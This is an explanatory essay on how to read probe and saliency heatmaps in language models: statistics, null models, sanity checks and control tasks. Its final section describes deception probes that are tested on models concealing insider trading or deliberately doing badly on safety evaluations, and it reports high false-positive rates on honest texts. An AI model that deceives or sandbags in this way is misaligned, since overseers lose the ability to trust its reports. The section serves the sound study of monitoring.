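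The blog post *Try training token-level probes* plots token scores from several probes trained on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Its author wanted a probe that would highlight the exact words that make a statement false, such as "London" in an answer about the capital of France. Probes trained on averaged or last-token activations classified whole answers fairly well, but their token scores were diffuse and often highlighted the wrong words. For the probe trained on averages, the highest-scoring token was the same in the true and false versions of an answer.

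The author then had another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, mark the false words in about 100 answers, and trained a probe on those labels. This probe highlighted mostly the false words. It also classified whole statements better than the probe trained on averages, although the two were tested on different sets. The evidence is limited because the author describes the displayed examples as lightly cherry-picked and the probe did not immediately generalise to statements in another format. A probe also cannot locate some errors at the word that causes them. In "the human heart has two chambers", when the model processes "two", it has no access to the next word, which makes the statement false.

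Regularisation limits how large a probe's weights can become. Weakening it made the averaged probe's heatmaps sharper, but the bright tokens were still the wrong ones, so a sharp heatmap does not show that the probe has found the right tokens.

Token positions also differ in what they contain. Zou and colleagues scored scenarios for utility in LLaMA-2-Chat-7B at two places in the prompt. At the last token, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 67.8% when the prompt included a user's suggested answer. At the word "happiness", a few tokens earlier, it fell only from 76.5% to 74.6%. The last token seems to mix the model's estimate of the scenario's utility with the user's suggestion, so a bright cell there would be harder to interpret. Position is less of a problem for the honesty scans, because their reading vectors came from all the tokens of the training statements.

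### From scores to colours

The researcher also chooses the range of scores that the colours cover. If most cells score between −2 and 2 but the first token scores 40, a range of −40 to 40 will make everything except the first token almost the same pale shade. Clipping the range to −2 and 2 brings back the detail but gives 2.1 and 40 the same colour. Clipping is often sensible if the caption gives the limits. Two panels meant for comparison need the same limits, because otherwise a text whose scores run from 0 to 1 can look identical to one whose scores run from 0 to 10.

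Scaling each row separately has an even larger effect. Take two layers and four tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 30 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Layer 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If the whole grid shares one colour scale, layer 5 is nearly blank and the concept seems to emerge late. The two rows look identical when each has its own scale, so the concept seems present from the start. Separate scales help when comparing tokens within a layer, but they hide differences between layers and spread the noise in an uninformative row across the full colour range.

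Thresholds and smoothing change the apparent edges of an event. Blanking every cell below some value makes a gradual change in score look abrupt. Smoothing replaces each score with an average over neighbouring tokens. With a window of three tokens centred on each position, the scores 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0 become 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0. The event now seems to start one token early, before the model has read the word that caused it. A window that covers only the current and earlier tokens avoids this, but still makes the event seem to last longer.

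These operations have good uses outside heatmaps. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes a probe that takes the maximum of a rolling average, which is a reasonable way to decide whether a whole conversation needs attention. Zou and colleagues' lie detector adds up scores over the middle 20 layers, where their reading vectors worked best. Both methods get a steadier signal by combining scores across tokens or layers, so their output is poor evidence of the exact token or layer at which something happened.

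Borland and Taylor argue in *Rainbow Color Map (Still) Considered Harmful* (2007) that the rainbow scale misleads viewers because its colours have no natural order and its brightness rises and falls. Viewers see edges where the hue changes quickly, even if the data change smoothly, and miss differences within a broad band of one hue. In a probe heatmap, such an edge could be mistaken for the layer at which a concept emerges. In *The Misuse of Colour in Science Communication* (2020), Crameri, Shephard and Heron recommend scales that people with colour-vision deficiencies can read and in which equal steps in the data look like equal steps in colour.

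A blue-white-red scale meets these requirements if its two sides are balanced, but it needs a meaningful zero. Readers naturally take red to mean "has the concept" and blue to mean "lacks it", but the zero of a raw projection may have no meaning.

### How 120 false hits become an event

A heatmap with 40 layers and 60 tokens has 2,400 cells. If a researcher highlights every cell whose score is higher than 95% of the scores at the same layer in ordinary text, then a plot of ordinary text will still have about 5% of its cells highlighted. That is about 120 cells whose scores reflect only ordinary variation.

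The 120 false hits cluster because neighbouring cells share much of their content, and this makes them harder for most readers to recognise as noise than if they were scattered evenly. If every column consists of four blocks of ten layers, and the scores within a block are practically identical, the grid contains only 240 independent values, of which about 12 will pass by chance. The expected number of highlighted cells is still 120, but they form about 12 streaks, each ten layers tall, and some of these will fall on interesting words.

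The simplest correction for multiple comparisons, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 2,400 tests, a cell would need a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme when there is no real effect) no higher than 0.05/2,400, or about 1 in 48,000. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* used Holm's method to compare reading positions, and counted all 18 comparisons the researchers had run, including some omitted from the table. Counting only the printed comparisons would have made the correction too weak. With all 18 counted, the strictest threshold was 0.05/18, or about 0.003.

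Both methods are stricter than necessary when neighbouring cells carry nearly the same information. A permutation test takes this overlap into account. The researcher starts with a set of matched pairs and computes the average difference at every cell. They then randomly swap the labels within pairs, recompute the grid and record its largest value. After a thousand repetitions, a cell in the real grid counts as a hit only if its value is higher than 95% of those largest values. To test whole patches of cells, the researcher instead records the size of the largest patch in each repetition. Brain-imaging researchers use the same methods on grids with many more cells. These tests require repeated measurements, so they can't be applied to a heatmap of a single transcript.

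### Fixing the layer and examples in advance

Correcting for the number of cells in a heatmap does not account for the other choices made in producing it. With three kinds of score, one or many directions, two training positions, and the option of subtracting a mean, a researcher can make 24 different heatmaps from the same activations. If each had an independent 5% chance of showing a striking pattern by accident, the chance that at least one would do so would be 71%. The heatmaps are not independent, so the true chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

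Choosing the best layer after seeing the test results can raise the score considerably. Zou and colleagues tested their truthfulness vectors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The 13B version of LLaMA-2-Chat scored 54.2% with the layer chosen on six separate examples and 64.2% with the layer that did best on the test. Some of that gap may reflect a better layer, which six examples may have been too few to identify. For the 7B model the gap was only 1.6 points. If a paper reported only the higher figure, readers could not tell how much of it came from the selection.

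Henry's results also give reason for caution about layers that seem special. Henry proposed probing at the layer just after a concept's direction settles, and this did better than probing at the layer of greatest separation in 341 of 493 cases. But the proposed layers were also deeper. In an intervention that compared them with other layers at a similar depth, they did better in only 263 cases, no better than chance. Henry concluded that the advantage came from depth.

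The remedy is to choose the layer, the score and the colour limits on one set of texts and draw the heatmap from another. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* compared layers by cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, and used layer 31 of 80. The choice of layer also depends on what the plot is for, since Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer for steering a behaviour can come well before the best layer for detecting it.

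If 5% of transcripts show an impressive pattern by chance, a researcher who looks through 100 will find about five, enough for a persuasive figure. It is better to choose examples by a rule fixed beforehand, such as the first five transcripts in the test set or five at random, and to report how many transcripts there were to choose from. Dramatic cases can still be worth showing if readers also see a typical case and a failure.

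### The line-up test

Statistical corrections apply to cells and patches, but claims about heatmaps usually rest on an overall impression. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, proposed a way to test that impression. The researcher hides the real plot among 19 null plots, which come from data without the effect, and asks someone who hasn't seen any of them to pick the one that looks different. A viewer who guesses has a 1 in 20 chance of being right, so a correct choice corresponds to the usual 5% threshold. If five viewers guess independently, the chance that three or more will be right is about 0.1%.

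Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2010) introduced the method to designers of data graphics in *Graphical Inference for Infovis*. One of their examples places a map of cancer deaths in Texas among maps of simulated deaths with no geographical pattern. The simulated maps also contain clusters that seem to need an explanation. Both papers suggest a warm-up in which people look only at null plots, to learn how much structure chance can produce.

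Null plots are difficult to make for a probe heatmap. Shuffling the cells would destroy the streaks that any real activations produce, so viewers could pick out the real plot at once just by looking for them. Random directions are also too weak a comparison, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they are nearly at right angles to any direction of interest. When Henry removed random directions from the activations, the separation between texts with and without a concept fell by 0.07%, compared with 66.3% for the concept's own direction.

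A better null plot uses the same text, model and training examples, but the researcher randomly swaps the labels within pairs before computing the direction. It has the same streaks, first-token stripe and words along the axis as the real plot, and its colour limits should follow the same rule. If viewers still pick out the real heatmap, its pattern depends on the labels. The line-up cannot show whether the labelled texts also differed in something other than the concept.

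## Repeating the plot on a randomised model

One way to test a heatmap is to replace the model's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything the model has learned, and draw the plot again. If the new heatmap looks much like the old one, the pattern is not evidence of anything the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed this test for saliency maps of image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Researchers had often chosen between saliency methods by how good the maps looked, and Adebayo and colleagues wanted a check that did not depend on appearance.

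### The original sanity checks

They randomised the weights in three ways. First, they randomised all of them at once. Second, in what they called cascading randomisation, they started at the output and randomised one more block of layers at each step until no learned weights remained. Third, they randomised a single layer and left the others as trained. After each change, they compared the new saliency map with the original.

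In a separate test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network could do this only by memorising, and on new images it did no better than guessing. If a method gives the same map for this network as for a properly trained one, the map gives no information about how images relate to their labels. The researchers gave the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, where an explanation that stayed the same would not explain the link between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

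The largest network was Inception v3, a photograph classifier, which they randomised in 17 steps. They also used two small networks trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and on pictures of clothing. They measured similarity by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the values, and by two measures of visual structure. One of these, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two images patch by patch.

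| Method | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the class score would change with each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | A weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's outputs, with weights from gradients | Passed |
| Guided Backprop | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at each step back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | Failed |
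| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | A gradient, or an average of several, multiplied by the pixel values | Mixed |

Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed, whichever layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Some other methods gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a small bird, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of randomisation, and the maps still scored as similar on measures that ignored signs. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The large values were in the same places, but their signs had become arbitrary, which someone comparing the pictures by eye could easily have missed.

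### Why an edge detector looks like an explanation

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply, without using a model or any training. But the edges in a photograph of a bird are mostly the bird's outline, so a viewer who expects an explanation to point at the bird will probably accept the edges as an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backprop and its variants produced the maps most similar to an edge detector's output.

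They worked out the reason using a very small network that slides one 3×3 filter over a greyscale image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel gave a positive result. In a uniform area, all nine positions give the same result, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some positions give a positive result and others don't, so the gradient differs. Edges can therefore show up even if the filter's weights are random.

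Multiplying by the input has a similar effect. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so with random weights it looks like static. Gradient × input multiplies this static by the image, so the shape of the image is still visible. In MNIST, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero everywhere except on the digit.

The equivalent of an edge detector for a probe heatmap is a word detector. A transformer with random weights still gives every occurrence of a token the same starting vector, so a probe trained on its activations can learn to score "gun" and "police" highly. The heatmap will look meaningful because those words are printed under the bright cells.

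### How the choice of task affects the verdict

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that Guided Backprop may have failed the sanity check because of the images used to test it. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network responds to the digit, its saliency map will highlight the digit, and so will the correct map for a trained network. The two maps can therefore match even if the method depends on the model.

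They described the problem in causal terms. The task determines what the trained model learns and also which images the researcher uses for the comparison, so it confounds the effect of the model on the map. Their corrected measure of that effect averages over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x)

Here S(x; M) is the saliency map of image x for model M, Mₜ is a model trained on task t, M′ is a random model, and the sum runs over the tasks that the image could belong to. The original test used only natural tasks.

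Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere other than where a random one does:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell complete digits from incomplete ones.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy.
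- They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of them determine the label. The network reached about 77% accuracy.

In all three cases, both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient produced clearly different maps for the trained network and the random one. In the second and third cases, both methods highlighted the object that determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between the many existing methods.

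Their evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye, which is a weakness because Adebayo and colleagues had found that visual inspection can mislead. I think the two results are still compatible. Guided Backprop can depend on the model, but with an ordinary photograph of one object, a viewer may not be able to tell from its map whether the network has learned anything.

The type of data matters too. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, repeated the cascading test on a BERT model that classified the sentiment of film reviews. Integrated gradients maps for Inception had kept much of the image's structure after randomisation, but for BERT the maps before and after randomisation had a median similarity close to zero. For text, researchers add up the values across a token's vector to get one score per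 token, and in that sum the positive and negative contributions of the input tend to cancel.

### Problems with randomising from the top down

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from conflicting test results for Guided Backprop. The method does badly on the cascading test, but in the paper's experiments it did much better than the gradient on an occlusion test, which blurs the regions with the highest scores in a map and measures how far the network's confidence falls.

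One of their two explanations is that noisy maps do well on the similarity measures. A map of pure noise is uncorrelated with any other map, so its SSIM after randomisation is close to the lowest possible and it appears highly sensitive to the model. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps gradient maps pass the randomisation test.

The other is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour intact. The lower layers still respond strongly to some parts of the image, and these strong activations tend to dominate the layers above even when their weights are random. Binder and colleagues considered a neuron that receives two equally large groups of activations, one ten times as strong as the other. They calculated that when the strong group's total contribution to the neuron is positive, the weak group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. Many networks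 also have skip connections, which carry a signal unchanged around a layer. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should not have changed much.

Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on the model's weights. They advise using the test to pass or fail a method, but not to rank the methods that pass. They also concede that occlusion is an imperfect standard, because blurred images are unlike anything the network saw in training.

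Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, recommend randomising from the bottom up or all at once. They also replaced the similarity measure. Their version calculates how much the entropy of the map's values, a measure of disorder, rises after complete randomisation:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

A faithful method should give a positive result. In a comparison of ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, none was consistently best.

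Top-down randomisation is even less suitable for probe heatmaps. The activation h(t, l) depends only on the embeddings and layers 1 to l, so randomising the top 30 layers of a 60-layer model leaves the bottom half of the heatmap unchanged, whether the probe is good or bad. A researcher should randomise the whole model, or work from the bottom layer up.

The probe also has to be retrained on the random model. The original concept vector is an arbitrary direction in that model's activations, so if a researcher reuses it, the pattern will probably vanish even if it was an artefact. A fair comparison repeats the whole procedure with the same training texts, rule for choosing a layer and colour limits.

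### The dead salmon and the random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They ran a standard analysis but deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, and found places in the scan that significantly predicted the emotional content of the pictures.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. In the paper, a "dead salmon" is an explanation that a full analysis returns for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. For the opening example, the researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a BERT with random weights, averaged the activations over each sentence, and extracted principal components at every layer. They then drew a grid of layers by components and coloured each cell where the component's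 correlation with the review's sentiment had a p-value below 0.05. A number of cells met this threshold. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

The coloured cells are less worrying than the probe's success, because a correction for multiple comparisons should remove them. The probe can succeed even on a model that has learned nothing about reviews, because the average of a sentence's token vectors still reflects which words the sentence contains. If "awful" always starts as the same random vector, a probe can learn that this vector is associated with bad reviews.

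The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretation can fail:

- Estimation error. The result varies with the random seed or the dataset, or the researcher has not corrected for the number of tests.
- Misspecification. Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as a linear probe would if the model stored the concept in a non-linear way.
- Non-identifiability. Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
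- A mismatch between measurement and claim. For example, a researcher shows that a concept is decodable and reports that the model computes it.

The random BERT combines estimation error with a mismatch. Comparison with null models mainly helps with the mismatch and does much less about non-identifiability, which is the deepest problem according to the paper. For example, several of Zou and colleagues' utility directions classified scenarios well but had very different effects on the model's behaviour. Each might have outperformed a random network, but that would not have shown which one to plot.

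### Calculating a p-value from random models

A single random network may score unusually high or low, so the paper recommends using many. The researcher draws B null models, repeats the analysis on each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real score) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The added 1s count the trained model as one of the draws. If training had made no difference, the trained model would be effectively one more random network. Its score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). Without the added 1s, a model that beat all 20 random networks would get a p-value of zero, which is far too strong a conclusion from 20 comparisons.

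The formula also limits how small p can be. With 20 null models the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested probes for word categories at 32 stages in the training of Pythia-160M. It used 20 shuffles of the labels for each category, so a result could reach p ≤ 0.05 only by beating all 20.

At a 5% significance level, the Bonferroni threshold for a heatmap of 2,400 cells is a p-value of 1 in 48,000, which no cell can reach with fewer than 47,999 random networks. Comparing only the highest probe accuracy in the trained model's grid with the highest in each random network's grid, as in a permutation test, requires far fewer networks.

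### Three probes against 100 random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments that use this test, each with B = 100. They give quite different results.

The sentiment experiment used 1,000 sentences and a linear probe at each layer of BERT. Every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The gap between the trained and random networks widened in the later layers, so the trained model may add something there that this test was too weak to confirm. A heatmap comparing these probes only with guessing would have shown sentiment at every layer, without showing that random weights could do nearly as well.

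In the second experiment, the probes labelled each word's part of speech in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier work had found. The probes did much better than always guessing the most common label, but their advantage over probes on random networks was much smaller and was significant only in the middle layers. The result fits the view that the middle layers do some grammatical processing, but most of the probes' accuracy comes from information in the words themselves.

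The third experiment tested whether Pythia-160M represents where places are. The researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of each place name and trained a linear model to predict latitude and longitude from these averages. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions explain. For the null models, they randomised the transformer blocks but kept the trained embeddings.

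The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, about 100 standard deviations above guessing. Passing them through random layers lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. A standard deviation here measures how much the random networks differ from one another, which can be very little, so a modest improvement in R² can be many standard deviations.

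So the model's layers seem to add some geographical information, but much of it was already in the embeddings. The random blocks also made the coordinates harder to read. A trained model that only kept R² at 0.45 would have scored higher than the random blocks without adding any information, so a researcher who claims that the layers construct a map should also compare each layer with layer 0.

### Sparse autoencoders on random models

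Some heatmaps colour tokens by the activity of a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of a probe. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The directions d make up the decoder. The encoder calculates the strengths z, most of which are zero for any given token. Each numbered pair of a direction and its strength is a latent. Researchers read the texts on which a latent is active and give it a name such as "legal terms", so they can find concepts without choosing them beforehand. Since an SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, they often have a language model write the descriptions. They then use another prompt to test how well each description predicts where the latent is active, which gives an auto-interpretability score.

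Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

- All weights redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix.
- The same, but with the trained embedding and output matrices kept.
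- The model as it was before training began.
- A control in which every token received new random noise in place of its embedding, so that the same word had a different vector each time.

In many settings, the SAEs from random models got scores similar to those from trained models. The scores were closer for the larger models than for the smallest. Only the control was clearly different, with scores near chance. This suggests that the scores depend heavily on each word having a consistent vector, which is true even in a random model.

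Heap and colleagues did find a difference with a finer measure, the spread of each latent's activity over different tokens. In random models, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained models, the spread grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. They claim only that a high average score does not show what SAEs have learned from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

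Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder and left the language model intact. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine with its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or above. On the model Gemma-2-2B, their baselines came close to fully trained SAEs:

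| Test | Random baseline | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baselines were less random than these figures suggest. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component 0.6 times its length. The match on editing came from the soft-frozen version, while a completely frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62. In one comparison, the share of variance the SAE could reconstruct also fell from 0.85 to about 0.6 when either the decoder or the encoder was frozen. Learning clearly helped, though less than the standard scores suggest.

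The result for predicting concepts is more troubling for heatmaps, because even a completely frozen decoder could match full training on that task, with a score of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A researcher who searches them all for a "deception" latent and plots the best match is therefore likely to get a plot that looks good.

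Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth recovered 43%. They present their findings as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

### Choosing a null model

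Each kind of null model keeps some things and destroys others, so the choice depends on the claim.

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the identity of each word | Did the pattern require any training? |
| Random blocks with trained embeddings | The trained word vectors as well | Did the layers contribute anything beyond the embeddings? |
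| Shuffled labels | The trained model and all its activations | Does the score depend on the real labels? |
| Random rotation | The lengths of the activations and the angles between them | Does the result depend on particular directions or coordinates? |

When a caption describes a model as computing something, the most informative baseline is usually a model with trained embeddings and random blocks. A fully random model is a weaker baseline, because a trained model can outperform it through its embeddings alone. A partly trained copy of the model can show when in training the pattern appeared.

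Training a probe on shuffled labels is a narrower test than researchers sometimes suppose. Only the probe is trained on the shuffled labels, whereas Adebayo and colleagues retrained the whole network. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 models to sort examples into three classes according to the evidence available to the model. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332, almost exactly chance, with shuffled ones. This suggests the testing procedure was sound, since a flaw such as choosing the best of many layers on the test data could have pushed the shuffled figure above chance. But a probe trained on random labels can't learn anything that would help on new examples, so even a probe that relied entirely on word identities would fall to chance.

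*Reasoning Theater* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same control. Its probes predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers from activations partway through the model's reasoning. A probe that combined many token positions reached 88% accuracy, compared with 32% for a linear one. A probe this flexible might be solving the questions itself. When trained on random labels, the same probe did no better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that it was reading out information the model already had. But random labels leave no question to solve, so even a probe that could solve the real questions would fail. Training the same probe on activations from a randomised model would be a better test.

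Rotation needs care as well. Let R be a random rotation of the activation space, so that each activation h becomes Rh. If the researcher retrains a linear probe with weights w after the rotation, it can learn the weights Rw and keep the same accuracy, because (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h. The comparison therefore can't count against the probe. If the researcher keeps the old concept vector v, then v·(Rh) equals (Rᵀv)·h, which is the original activation scored along a random direction. Henry's results showed that random directions are a weak comparison. Rotation is more useful for checking claims about single neurons or a lens. A lens relies on the model's own output directions, so it should produce nonsense when the activations no longer line up with them.

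### What a match or a difference means

A trained model that only matches its null model may still contain the information being probed for. In the part-of-speech experiment, the layers that did no better than the random networks still contained a great deal of grammatical information, because much of it is available from the words themselves and survives random layers. The trained model could be using this information. The match is evidence against the claim that the layers computed it, or that it first arose at a particular layer.

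A match can also come from a weak test. If a probe on the embeddings already reaches 95% accuracy, the layers can add little. With few examples, noise can hide a real improvement, as may have happened with the upward trend in the sentiment experiment. A task that a probe cannot solve from the words alone would be a fairer test of whether the trained layers make a difference.

Beating the null model shows that training raised the score, but not that the model learned the concept in the caption or uses the information. Pythia's final layers, for example, beat random blocks at predicting coordinates. The model might have learned coordinates as such, or it might have learned which countries and languages the names belong to, from which a probe could estimate latitude and longitude fairly well. In either case, the model might not use the coordinates in any of its predictions, and the comparison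 would give the same result.

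## Checking against control labels, control texts and simple baselines

A heatmap can still mislead even if the probe outperforms one trained on a randomised model. Control labels test whether the probe has memorised its training data, control texts test whether its score follows the topic or wording of a text, and simple baselines test whether the activations provide any information that the text alone does not.

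### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is trained on labels, so it may learn the task from them without finding anything that the language model had already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do this. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels and kept that label wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be labeled an adverb in every sentence.

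The language model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A control task deliberately gives the probe something consistent to memorise, so it measures how good the probe is at memorising. Shuffling the labels example by example is a different test because it removes that consistency.

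Hewitt and Liang tried several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with far fewer hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it could also memorise random labels for most of the vocabulary, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the same work, compares this to a camera, which hasn't learned to classify images just because someone can train a network to classify its photographs.

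The simplest probes seem to miss some grammatical information. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, neural network probes remained the most accurate even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned them for selectivity.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). A plot of accuracy alone would make the first layer look better for parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the probe may do better there because word identities are easier to read from the first layer, but they left the question open. Researchers can print the control accuracy beside each row of a heatmap to show where this might be happening.

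### Objections to control tasks

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is too unlike language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it has only one label. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task but not for the real one. On this view, a high control score shows that a probe can memorise, but not whether it solved the real task that way.

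*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses a prompt in place of a separate classifier. It scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on the control task comes from the probe alone. The activations have to supply the identity of each word, so a layer that identifies words clearly makes the control task easier for any probe.

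*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the labels, given the activations. This measure reflects both the probe's final accuracy and the effort needed to learn the task. The paper reports that the measure works without tuning the probe's size.

Low selectivity therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the probe memorised. Researchers can also adapt control labels to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. One control gives all the activations at a position the same random label.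 Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. This preserves each position's success rate, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can use only position.

The paper measures success by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ordering). All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes could therefore distinguish successes from failures at the same position, so position alone does not explain their results. This control suits heatmaps because token position is one of their axes, and a probe that has learned position will produce a convincing gradient on any text.

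### How the best-known deception probes work

Control labels test for memorisation, but a probe that has memorised nothing can still have learned the wrong concept. Deception probes are the main example. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained the best-known ones in 2025 on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. In each training pair, the model's reply is the same factual statement, but one version begins with the honest instruction from the honesty scans of Zou and colleagues, and the other with the dishonest one. The researchers insert the reply instead of having the model write it. They leave out its last five tokens, so it might end at "The blue whale is the", before the statement has become true or false. They then train a logistic regression on the activations at the remaining tokens to tell which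 instruction preceded them. To score a new reply, they average the scores of its tokens.

The probe did well, with an AUROC above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Bajwa and Poesio cite an AUROC of 0.964 for a set of role-plays in which each character has a reason to lie. However, the probe also fired on some completely honest replies, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that it might be detecting topics related to deception.

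### Honest texts that set off the probes

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues tested this suspicion in *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on human-like failures of AI. They wrote texts that resemble deception on the surface but in which the model is not trying to fool anyone, so any detection would be a false positive. Then they ran two of the Goldowsky-Dill probes on these texts, one trained on the instructed pairs and the other on the role-plays.

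| Control text | Example | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | The model calls the Mona Lisa "utterly-unknown", with obvious irony | 87–100% |
| "Wrong answers only" | In a game, the Eiffel Tower supports a family of dancing vines | 87–100% |
| Recital | An actor rehearses a student's invented excuse | 87–100% |
| Translation | A translator puts a false sick-day excuse into Spanish | Below 36% |
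| Paraphrase | A writing assistant rewords an injured athlete's claim to be fit | Below 36% |
| Alien | A newly arrived alien describes the Earth | Below 36% |
| Medieval peasant | A 14th-century farmer says the eye can see evil spirits | 4% (instructed pairs), 96% (role-plays) |

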